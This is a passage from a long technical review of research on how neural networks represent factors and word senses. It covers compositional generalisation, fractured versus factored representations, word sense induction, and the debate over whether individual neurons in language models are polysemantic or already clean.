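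According to Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, the difficult cases in Montero's work are those where factors interact, as shape and orientation do because a quarter turn changes the picture of a heart but not that of a square. They designed an attention layer for such cases, based on Smolensky's method of multiplying role vectors by the vectors that fill them. Here the roles are properties such as colour, and the fillers are values such as red. The task was to copy one property from one object to another. On withheld combinations, their layer made smaller errors than an ordinary attention layer, even after they added a component that mixed shape and colour. However, they supplied the separated factors by hand and tested only a single layer.

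### Factors that start separate and become mixed

A model might fail on new combinations of factors because it never separated the factors properly. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, ruled out this explanation by giving networks perfectly separated factors as input. The networks had to draw one blurred dot at a given position, and received the horizontal position x and the vertical position y through separate units. The training images covered every value of x and every value of y, but none had a dot in a square region in the middle.

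Liang and colleagues tried several codes for the two numbers, and the networks largely failed in that region with all of them. The networks drew several dots instead of one, overlaying memorised dots that shared one coordinate with the target. Their output was close to the sum of what they drew for the right x with an average of the trained y values and what they drew for the right y with an average of the trained x values.

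To find out what happened to the factors on the way, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's state changes when x or y shifts slightly:

Factorisation = 1 − |g(x, y)| / (g(x, x) + g(y, y))

Here g(x, y) is the dot product of the two changes, and g(x, x) and g(y, y) are their squared lengths. The score is 1 if the changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. The score fell gradually from layer to layer, and the layers distorted the withheld region in particular.

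A gradual decline is weak evidence that mixing the factors caused the failure. Two remedies that kept the factors apart for longer provide better evidence. One gave each value of x and y its own image-sized grid inside the network and penalised complicated grids during training. The grids developed stripes, and errors in the withheld region fell. Networks without the penalty had the lowest error on trained positions and the highest on withheld ones.

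The other remedy changed only the training data. Liang and colleagues added pictures of a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. Networks that saw only stripes drew a cross at withheld positions. After some further training on dots elsewhere in the image, they drew a dot where the stripes would meet. The number of training images needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width when networks trained on dots alone, but only in proportion to the width when stripes were added.

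Both remedies require the researcher to know the factors already, and a blurred dot has only two. But the experiment shows that separating the factors perfectly at one stage of a network does not guarantee generalisation at the end.

### When separation is necessary

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that separated factors are nevertheless indispensable. Their theorem concerns an encoder that turns each image into a vector, and linear classifiers that read one property each from that vector. It has these conditions:

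- The encoder stays fixed. Gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps to reduce error, trains only the classifiers, with a standard loss called cross-entropy.
- There are *k* properties with two values each.
- The classifiers must be right about every combination after training on any permitted set. The permitted sets are either all those with 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those with one combination plus *k* others that each differ from it in one property.
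- The classifiers must assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set they trained on.

If all this holds, the vector for every combination is a sum with one term per property:

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

The change in the vector from switching one property must also be at right angles to the change from switching any other. The formula resembles the decomposition that Houghton and colleagues applied to nouns and verbs, but it has no remainder specific to each combination.

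An example with two properties shows why the right angles matter. Both arrangements below are exact sums of a colour term and a shape term:

| | Right angles | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| red square | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| blue square | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Suppose the colour classifier trains on everything except the red square. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. In both arrangements, that boundary is at a first number of 0.5, with red below and blue above. The red square's first number is 0 in the right-angled arrangement, so the classifier labels it red. In the slanted arrangement its first number is 1, so the classifier labels it blue. Another boundary would classify all four slanted objects correctly, but gradient descent does not tend towards it because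 it leaves a narrower margin between the training objects.

Uselis and colleagues then looked for this geometry in existing versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. A sum with one term for each property explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant part of the vectors, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The directions for different properties were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

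They also trained classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose vectors were closer to a sum were more accurate. This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways, and something else about the better vision models might explain both results.

In practice, the theorem supports a weaker claim than the word "requires" in the title suggests. Developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset, and don't expect identical probabilities after retraining on a different half of the possible combinations. A model can generalise usefully without meeting the theorem's conditions. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that identical probabilities are an idealisation.

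The result of Uselis and colleagues is compatible with that of Liang and colleagues because the two concern different places in a network. Under the theorem's conditions, the factors must be separate in the last vector before a linear classifier. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, so separation there is sufficient for generalisation. Separation in an earlier layer is not sufficient, because later layers can mix the factors again.

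The input in the dot experiment already had the required geometry, since x and y entered through separate units. A linear classifier attached to the input could have identified the coordinates of a withheld dot. Drawing the dot is harder because a blurred dot is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe, while their sum is a cross. A linear readout can only add, so the network needs further layers, and those layers can memorise. This may partly explain why disentanglement scores predicted so little in the earlier studies, because a score for one layer does not measure how later layers use that layer's output.

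### Two networks that draw the same skull

Disentanglement scores describe a network's states, but a network's weights can also be more or less orderly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw almost the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and returns the pixel's colour.

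One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures at a time, and visitors chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could produce the skull without aiming for it, and its ancestors became symmetrical and then face-like long before they resembled a skull.

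Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rewriting the evolved one in standard layers without changing its computation, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

Since the input is a grid of pixels, one can also display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The pictures from the trained network are irregular patchworks, with no symmetry until the output.

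Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts, such as one part drawing the left half of a symmetrical face and another drawing the right. It is entangled because properties that should vary independently affect one another, so changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart. "Unified" is close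 to what Conklin and Smith mean by regularity, and "factored" is close to what they mean by factor disentanglement. The paper's hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, and that these may limit generalisation, creativity and further learning even in large models.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one when viewed along different axes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

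### How far the skull generalises

The comparison covers three images, including the skull, all from tiny networks. The evolved networks also had an advantage in the weight test. Visitors to Picbreeder chose among pictures from altered networks, so lineages in which alterations gave appealing results were more likely to survive. The orderly response to changed weights is therefore partly a result of the visitors' choices. Gradient descent only trained each network to match one finished picture, which did not reward such a response.

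The skull also provides no evidence about generalisation in the usual sense. The picture includes every pixel the network is meant to handle, so there are no unseen inputs on which the evolved network could do better.

Gradient descent may not be the cause either. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions in the Picbreeder setting, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite a 2011 experiment in which evolution towards a fixed target picture, without human choices, produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder had. This suggests that pursuing one fixed target matters more than the training algorithm.

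Two later studies tested whether the tidier organisation has practical benefits. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks further on part of their inputs and checked whether the networks forgot the rest. In their simplest case, the function y = |x|, they built a network by hand that computes |x| once, so that a single later weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained it to lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, 20 times, using only positive values of x. When the slope changed in small steps, the hand-built network remained much more accurate for negative x than conventionally trained networks did. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which lacks the symmetry of |x|.

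Similarly, the evolved picture networks forgot less than trained networks when a change suited their structure, as opening the skull's mouth did, but not when the target was an X painted across one side. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, which is consistent with the idea from the language experiments that spare capacity weakens the pressure for regularity. These small networks therefore do show a benefit, but only for changes that fit the regularities they already have.

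Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They trained a small second network alongside the main one to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network had to solve its task while keeping its activity easy to compress. To stop the second network from adapting to the most irregular activity, they trained it only on the examples it already reconstructed best.

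Their main test used a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97, in which 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1. Like the parsing models, such networks typically generalise long after mastering the training problems. Sheppard and colleagues counted the steps until accuracy on unseen problems reached 99 per cent. In the version that compressed attention weights separately for each problem, the medians over eight runs were:

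| Second network | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| None | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | 33,000 |
| Trained on all examples | 41,000 |
| Trained on the best-reconstructed examples | 13,000 |

All of these runs also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The fastest variant, which compressed each attention connection across problems, took 8,000 steps.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Sheppard and colleagues deliberately altered the pressure on the representations. But generalisation took a third of the time even with a random second network, so much of the effect comes from squeezing activity through a narrow channel, whether or not that channel has learned any regularities. Activity can also be compressible without being separated into factors. The pressure can even hinder generalisation. All eight runs without a second network generalised within 150,000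 steps, but only one of eight did when a random, untrained network compressed each attention connection across problems.

### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues cite inconsistent answers from language models as support for their hypothesis. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence.

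These examples are few and involve old models. The inference from them is also uncertain, because a model might have one procedure for addition and sometimes give it the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues also argue that a model can answer correctly and still have a fractured representation, as with the skull. If so, researchers cannot refute the hypothesis from behaviour alone and have to look inside the models or control how they learn.

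Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite orderly, low-dimensional patterns in the hidden states for numbers, colours and days of the week. But Kumar and colleagues cite work on the Othello network that found rules tied to particular squares where a general rule would have been enough. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may develop unified representations for topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones for other topics.

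*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, although Howe and Wingate did not design it as one. They created up to eight copies of a vocabulary and encoded each piece of English text in one of them. "Apple" then has up to eight token numbers, whose starting vectors are unrelated. The efficient solution is for the model to separate the content of a text from the copy it uses, and to learn the content once.

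The models mostly did not learn this solution. A model with 42 million parameters took five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one vocabulary. Learning every copy separately could take up to eight times as many steps. The final loss was also higher with more copies in all six model sizes, up to about a billion parameters.

A unified solution existed. When Howe and Wingate gave each word the same starting vector in every copy of the vocabulary, the model learned as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though the vectors were free to drift apart. This is good evidence that sharing content across forms makes learning more efficient, and that ordinary training can fail to produce that sharing.

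Howe and Wingate included texts that appeared first in one copy of the vocabulary and then in another, but this translation practice helped surprisingly little. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but when there were few copies, they still learned each copy largely separately. With eight copies, enough practice did reduce the penalty, though in the billion-parameter model this happened only when translation pairs made up half of the data.

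Copied vocabularies are an extreme case, since real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words. Howe and Wingate also trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese. A shared vocabulary gave only a small advantage over completely separate ones, but the larger models had too little training to show whether this would last. Their results, mostly from single runs, support the "fractured" half of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis for small models, but leave open whether the problem persists in larger ones.

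Another of their experiments suggests that duplication sometimes does less harm than sharing. They trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as biographies and as questions with answers. Models trained only on biographies could complete 83.8 per cent of the facts in that format. Adding the questions reduced this to 18.8 per cent when both formats used the same vocabulary, but only to 51.5 per cent when each had its own. The questions apparently took up most of the models' limited capacity, and separate vocabularies partly protected the biographies, even though the models then had to learn every fact twice.

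## Whether language models keep the senses of a word apart

An ambiguous word has one form and several meanings, so a model has to avoid applying too much of what it learns about one meaning to the others. Howe and Wingate's experiment tested the opposite problem. One word had up to eight forms, and the models mostly failed to apply what they had learned about one form to the others. Conklin and Smith's parsing tasks had too little ambiguity to test whether hidden states cluster by sense, so the evidence has to come from other research.

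### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures whether labelled points form separate groups. For one hidden state, let *a* be its average distance to the other states with the same label, and *b* its average distance to the states of the nearest other label. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the state is much nearer to its own group than to the other, 0 if equally near to both, and negative if nearer to the other group. The score for a set is the average over its states.

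Marques and colleagues built their toolkit for words such as "current", which can refer to electricity, a type of bank account or the movement of the sea. Suppose, for simplicity, that each hidden state is a single number, with the electrical uses at 0 and 1 and the financial uses at 4 and 5. For the state at 0, *a* is 1 and *b* is 4.5, so it scores 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The state at 1 scores 0.71 because it is nearer to the financial uses. The average over all four states is 0.75.

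Adding two ocean uses at 20 and 21 gives these averages:

| States compared | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Electrical and financial | 0.75 |
| Electrical and ocean | 0.95 |
| Financial and ocean | 0.94 |
| All three together | 0.81 |

The pooled figure is misleading because *b* depends only on the nearest other group. In the pooled calculation, the electrical states average only 0.75, even though they are very far from the ocean states. Leaving out the financial uses would raise that average to 0.95 without changing the electrical states. Marques and colleagues therefore compare only two groups at a time.

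The score is a ratio of distances computed over all of a model's dimensions, because a two-dimensional plot can make groups look more or less separate than they are. Each distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which doesn't change when the whole space is rotated. Because the score is a ratio, it works better than soft entropy when all the hidden states point in roughly the same direction.

The toolkit uses an article's Wikipedia category as a stand-in for the sense of a word in it, so nobody has to label senses by hand. Researchers have to choose the categories before they compute any scores. A broad category such as "Geography" would be a poor choice for "current" because it mixes economic and physical geography.

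This saves a lot of work, but it can confuse sense with topic. "Water" means the same thing in an article about turbines as in one about utility companies, but its hidden states would probably differ. Running the toolkit on words with only one sense would show how much separation comes from topic alone. Marques and colleagues describe the toolkit but report no results from it.

### Sorting uses without a list of senses

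A harder test is to give an algorithm the hidden states without labels and check whether its groups match the senses. Computational linguists call this task word sense induction. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that earlier tests made the task unrealistic by choosing mostly ambiguous words. A system tested on such data never has to discover which words are ambiguous. In one popular dataset, most words also had exactly 100 examples each.

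They built a more natural test from SemCor, a set of English texts in which people have marked each word with its sense in the dictionary WordNet. They picked verbs at random until they had about 10,000 uses, and did the same for nouns and for adjectives. Some words had one sense and others had several, with an average close to two.

Their main method clusters the hidden states of BERT, an encoder, and of versions trained further to recognise when two uses share a sense. They tried every layer and reported the best one. The simplest competitor puts all uses of a word into a single cluster:

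| Method | Verbs | Nouns | Adjectives | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 65.7 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 73.6 |
| BERT-large | 65.8 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large trained further on Wiktionary | 67.8 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 71.8 |
| One cluster per use | 25.5 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 24.1 |

The best earlier system, which learns several vectors for each word during training, scored 73.0. Mosolova and colleagues also prompted three language models from 2024 to sort the sentences directly. GPT-4o scored 66.9, and two Llama models scored 64.2 and 59.7.

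Putting all of a word's uses in one cluster is hard to beat because of how the B-cubed score works. For each use, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and recall is the share of its sense that ended up in the same cluster. The score combines the two. Suppose a word occurs nine times in one sense and once in another. A single cluster has an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for a combined score of 0.90. A system that correctly isolates the rare use but splits the other nine into groups of five and four has perfect precision, but its average recall is 0.56, so its combined score is only 0.71.

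The scoring is even stricter for a word with only one sense, since a single cluster gets a perfect score and any split lowers it. Verbs, the most ambiguous of the three classes, were the only ones for which clustering BERT's states beat the baseline.

### The models, the clustering or the dictionary

These scores do not prove that models muddle the senses of words, because the hidden states came only from BERT and its relatives, which are small by current standards. Mosolova and colleagues tested larger models only by prompting them, which partly measured how well the models handle long lists. After about 300 examples, the Llama models tended to stop, repeat themselves or write irrelevant sentences.

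Models do better when they are given the categories. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading language models matched specialised systems at identifying a word's sense in context. Much weaker models also contain information about word senses. A simple classifier that Ait Hou and Hwa trained on the internal activity of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, identified the senses of 20 ambiguous words with 88.3 per cent accuracy.

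Much of the reason for the poor results seems to be the clustering. One of the two algorithms chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. That score uses the distance to another cluster, so it needs at least two and can never select a single cluster for a word. Mosolova and colleagues used a default when the score was undefined. The other algorithm tended to make fewer clusters, and it always did better on nouns.

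More data and outside resources also raised the scores without any change to the model. Adding 150 unlabelled sentences per word raised BERT-large's score to 73.6, equal to the baseline, but on the final test set it scored slightly below the baseline (74.0 against 74.4). A system that took example sentences and the number of senses from Wiktionary, and also used it for further training, scored 76.0 on that set.

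A model can also lose points for grouping a word's uses sensibly but differently from the dictionary WordNet, a bias that Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge. The lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff went much further in his 1997 article *I Don't Believe in Word Senses*. Lexicographers make senses by sorting examples of a word's use into groups, and he argued that the right groups depend on what the dictionary is for. For instance, an English speaker may see only one sense in "river", while a translator into French has to choose between *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, and *rivière*, which usually does not. If Kilgarriff is right, there is no single set of senses that a model ought to match.

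Data from people suggest a less drastic view. Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen, who created RAW-C, asked people how related two uses of a word were instead of asking them to sort the uses into separate senses, and the answers varied by degree. In *Word meaning is both categorical and continuous* (2023), they report two experiments in which neither a list of separate senses nor a continuous space of meanings fully explained people's responses, and a combination of the two explained them best.

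On that view, uses of "school" as a building and as an institution should lie fairly close together, the two kinds of "bank" should lie far apart, and crossing from one sense to another should add some extra distance. We shouldn't expect tight clusters with empty space between them. Mosolova and colleagues' results count against the simplest clustering criterion, which requires senses to be separated clearly enough for a standard algorithm to find them unaided. They provide little evidence about whether hidden states follow the graded pattern, because a yes-or-no list of senses can't measure it.

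### What a word means before context

Researchers usually look for word senses in hidden states from the middle or end of a model. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, instead studied the starting vectors, which context has not yet affected. They wanted to know whether these vectors contain meaning or only distinguish one word from another. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people don't store fixed word meanings but construct meaning each time they use a word. A model could work like that if its starting vectors were arbitrary placeholders.

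One study divided the starting vectors of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. It set aside 74 clusters of symbols, word fragments and other uninteresting tokens. Many of the rest grouped words by spelling or grammar, such as words with a capital letter or verbs ending in "-ed". But 67 had a recognisable theme. One contained words such as "legs", "knee", "neck", "thigh" and "muscle", another time zones, and another vampires, monsters and dragons. A second study compared the clusters with ratings of words for properties such as pleasantness and concreteness, and also found that the vectors carried information about meaning.

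The 67 themes are Grindrod and Grindrod's own interpretations of the clusters, and people easily find themes in lists. But a cluster of time zones or a cluster of body parts is unlikely to form by chance. At least the strong form of the placeholder idea looks wrong for this model.

These vectors can't separate a word's senses, because each token has only one vector. In the cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod call "colours and flavours", the most central words are "orange", "chocolate", "wooden", "purple" and "tomato". "Orange" and "chocolate" are each both a colour and something to eat, so their vectors may sit between the colour words and the flavour words and help to hold them together. This suggests that a model begins with something like an average of a word's meanings, and that its layers have to move the hidden state towards the right one.

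### Neurons and superposition

Part of that work happens in the small network that processes each token's vector after attention. In GPT-2 this network has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state.

Early studies found neurons that respond to more than one concept, which researchers call polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron was not a natural unit for understanding a network. "Polysemantic" is easy to confuse with "polysemous", which describes a word with related meanings. The things a polysemantic neuron responds to seem to be unrelated.

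The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Three concepts can share just two numbers if they point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the largest value identifies it. When all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. This works as long as few concepts occur at once. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so they interfere much less.

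If superposition is common, studying neurons one at a time won't show what a model represents. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept.

### Shared words and shared meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that some apparent superposition was really ambiguity in the language. A neuron that fires for both kinds of "bank" looks as if it has two unrelated jobs, but it may just be responding to the word "bank". To find out, they compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

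| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | financial "bank" and river "bank" |
| Different words | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, with at least five sentences for each sense, and kept only senses that WordNet places far apart. Their results are therefore less open than Mosolova and colleagues' to the objection that the senses are too finely divided. For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the neurons' activity was at the target word.

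In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, one word in two senses produced more similar activity than two words with one meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express this gap as a share of the full range:

R = (same word, different meaning − different words, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

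R is 0 if form and meaning matter equally and 1 if only form matters. It was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B, and in GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 between the first layer and the last.

Some of this was inevitable, because both senses of "bank" start from the same vector, while synonyms start from different ones and seldom mean exactly the same thing. Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether the effect was inherited from the starting vectors by computing R for those vectors too. A higher R among the neurons would show that the model had added something. But R was already between 0.71 and 0.88 for the starting vectors, and it is well below that in most of GPT-2's layers. The published figures fit a simpler explanation, in which the word's identity comes in with the token and context gradually dilutes it.

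### Removing the neurons that distinguish senses

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses. For each neuron, they took the difference between its average activations for the two senses and divided it by the typical spread of its activations. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were sense-selective.

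That is a small number, and chance may account for some of it. With only five sentences per sense and normally distributed activations, about one neuron in 75 would pass the threshold even if none were related to sense. That proportion falls quickly for words with more examples.

Ablation is a better check. For 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with their average values and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so higher perplexity means worse predictions.

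| Neurons removed | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for one sense worsened predictions for that sense and barely changed those for the other. Ait Hou and Hwa calculate that this effect was 6.6 times as specific as that of removing sense-blind neurons. The effect is clear for sense B, but for sense A it is no larger than the effect of removing random neurons, which oddly improved the predictions. The contrast was also weaker in larger models. Removing selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing the other groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters.

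The distinction has some practical use. One method for editing a fact stored in a model can accidentally disturb a word's other senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted the edits to sense-selective neurons, a score for how well the edit stayed within one sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant but small improvement.

### Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate what neurons mix together, so they should separate the two senses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 32 per cent of the features active for ambiguous words in GPT-2 responded about equally to both senses, as did 19 to 36 per cent in Pythia-410M, another small model. Giving the GPT-2 autoencoder four times as many features made almost no difference, which suggests that a shortage of features is not the only problem.

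Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these features encode the form of a word, but their leading example doesn't fit that description well. One GPT-2 feature does not change with the sense of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and it is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A feature that responds to so many words can't be identifying any one of them. It may track something unrelated to word meaning, such as grammar or position in the sentence, in which case there is no reason for it to change with the sense of "cell".

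Sense-blind features are of at least two kinds. Some respond to a particular word whatever it means, and others have nothing to do with particular words. Only the first kind supports the claim that shared word forms are mistaken for superposition. The evidence for that claim is stronger among neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa picked out neurons that responded reliably to one word, without using sense labels, and found that 67.3 per cent were sense-blind. Even so, a deliberately cautious correction for word form removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged.

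### The argument that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish some of the original examples of superposition and now considers them mistakes. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two clean poles. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

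In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by a generous measure. Cammarata credits the change since then to better tools and newer models, and attributes most of what is still hard to interpret to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who examined it only after training, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture.

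The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one role. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or a clearly dominant one, but that some were genuinely polysemantic.

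At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron contributes only one concept, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

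Other researchers had been moving in the same direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which removes one reason for training the autoencoders. But the matter isn't settled even within Anthropic, where Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026).

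### Objections to clean neurons

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, agrees that many neurons are closer to having a single meaning than people thought, but still expects superposition. Models seem to carry out more separate computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons, and Heimersheim sees no way to do that if every neuron has a single meaning. Heimersheim also worries that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it represents. Some of Cammarata's experiments found no superposition in a layer reduced to ten neurons, but this is weak evidence against it because superposition only works well with large numbers of neurons.

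Another objection concerns how few neurons a model needs at any moment. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in their model, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. Tigges and colleagues had also left one part of their model untouched, and when that part is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, not the published 7.8 per cent.

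These figures make it less likely that anyone could understand a large model's computation neuron by neuron. They are still compatible with the claim that each neuron has one function, since 286,000 such neurons could be active at once.

Linsefors (2026) offers a possible compromise in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the hidden states but not in the neurons, partly because using it everywhere would create too much interference. Hidden states also need it more, since a hidden state in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, while each layer has four times as many neurons writing to it. If Linsefors is right, the single dimensions that Conklin and Smith measured would rarely line up with single concepts, even in a model where every neuron represents a single concept.

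### Single-purpose and blind to sense

Ait Hou and Hwa's results and Cammarata's can both be true, because a neuron's single function may be to process a particular word. A neuron that fires whenever "bank" appears, and adds the same pattern each time, has one function but doesn't distinguish the financial sense from the river sense. Ait Hou and Hwa's work also supports Cammarata's argument, since it suggests that some neurons look polysemantic only because English uses one word for several things.

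Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same simple effect on the output in both cases, although the topics that activate it look like a strange mixture of computing and religion.

A model can keep the senses of a word apart even if no single neuron is specific to one sense. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector in the contexts that activate it. One neuron might respond to the word "bank" and another to any text about water. When both fire, their combined effect on the hidden state differs from the effect when only the first fires, as in a text about loans. Ait Hou and Hwa's measure would count the water neuron as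 sense-selective for "bank", because it is active for one sense and silent for the other. Researchers would have to check whether a neuron also fires at other words in the same passage to tell whether it responds to a sense or a topic.

Neurons that look blind to a word's senses one at a time can still distinguish them as a group. Suppose 100 neurons each differ between two senses by only 0.3 times their typical spread, well under the 0.5 that Ait Hou and Hwa set as the limit for blindness. If their fluctuations are independent, the sum of their activations differs by 3 times its typical spread, well past the threshold for selectivity. Something like this may explain two of Ait Hou and Hwa's results that seem to conflict. On the SemCor sentences, a classifier limited to sense-blind GPT-2 neurons was 41.9 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. On a different set of 20 words, a classifier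 using sense-blind neurons reached 83.6 per cent, close to the 89.8 per cent it reached with sense-selective ones. Some of those 20 words may have one very common sense, which would make high accuracy easier, but the sense-blind neurons probably did distinguish senses better as a group than individually.

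## Compression and performance across 47 language models

Dictionaries are an awkward standard for hidden states because people disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins. Under a standard based on prediction, a model should keep the distinctions that help it predict the text that follows and can drop the rest. Conklin and colleagues applied this idea to dozens of language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They compare training to making an MP3 file, which saves space by leaving out sounds that people can't hear.

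### The information bottleneck

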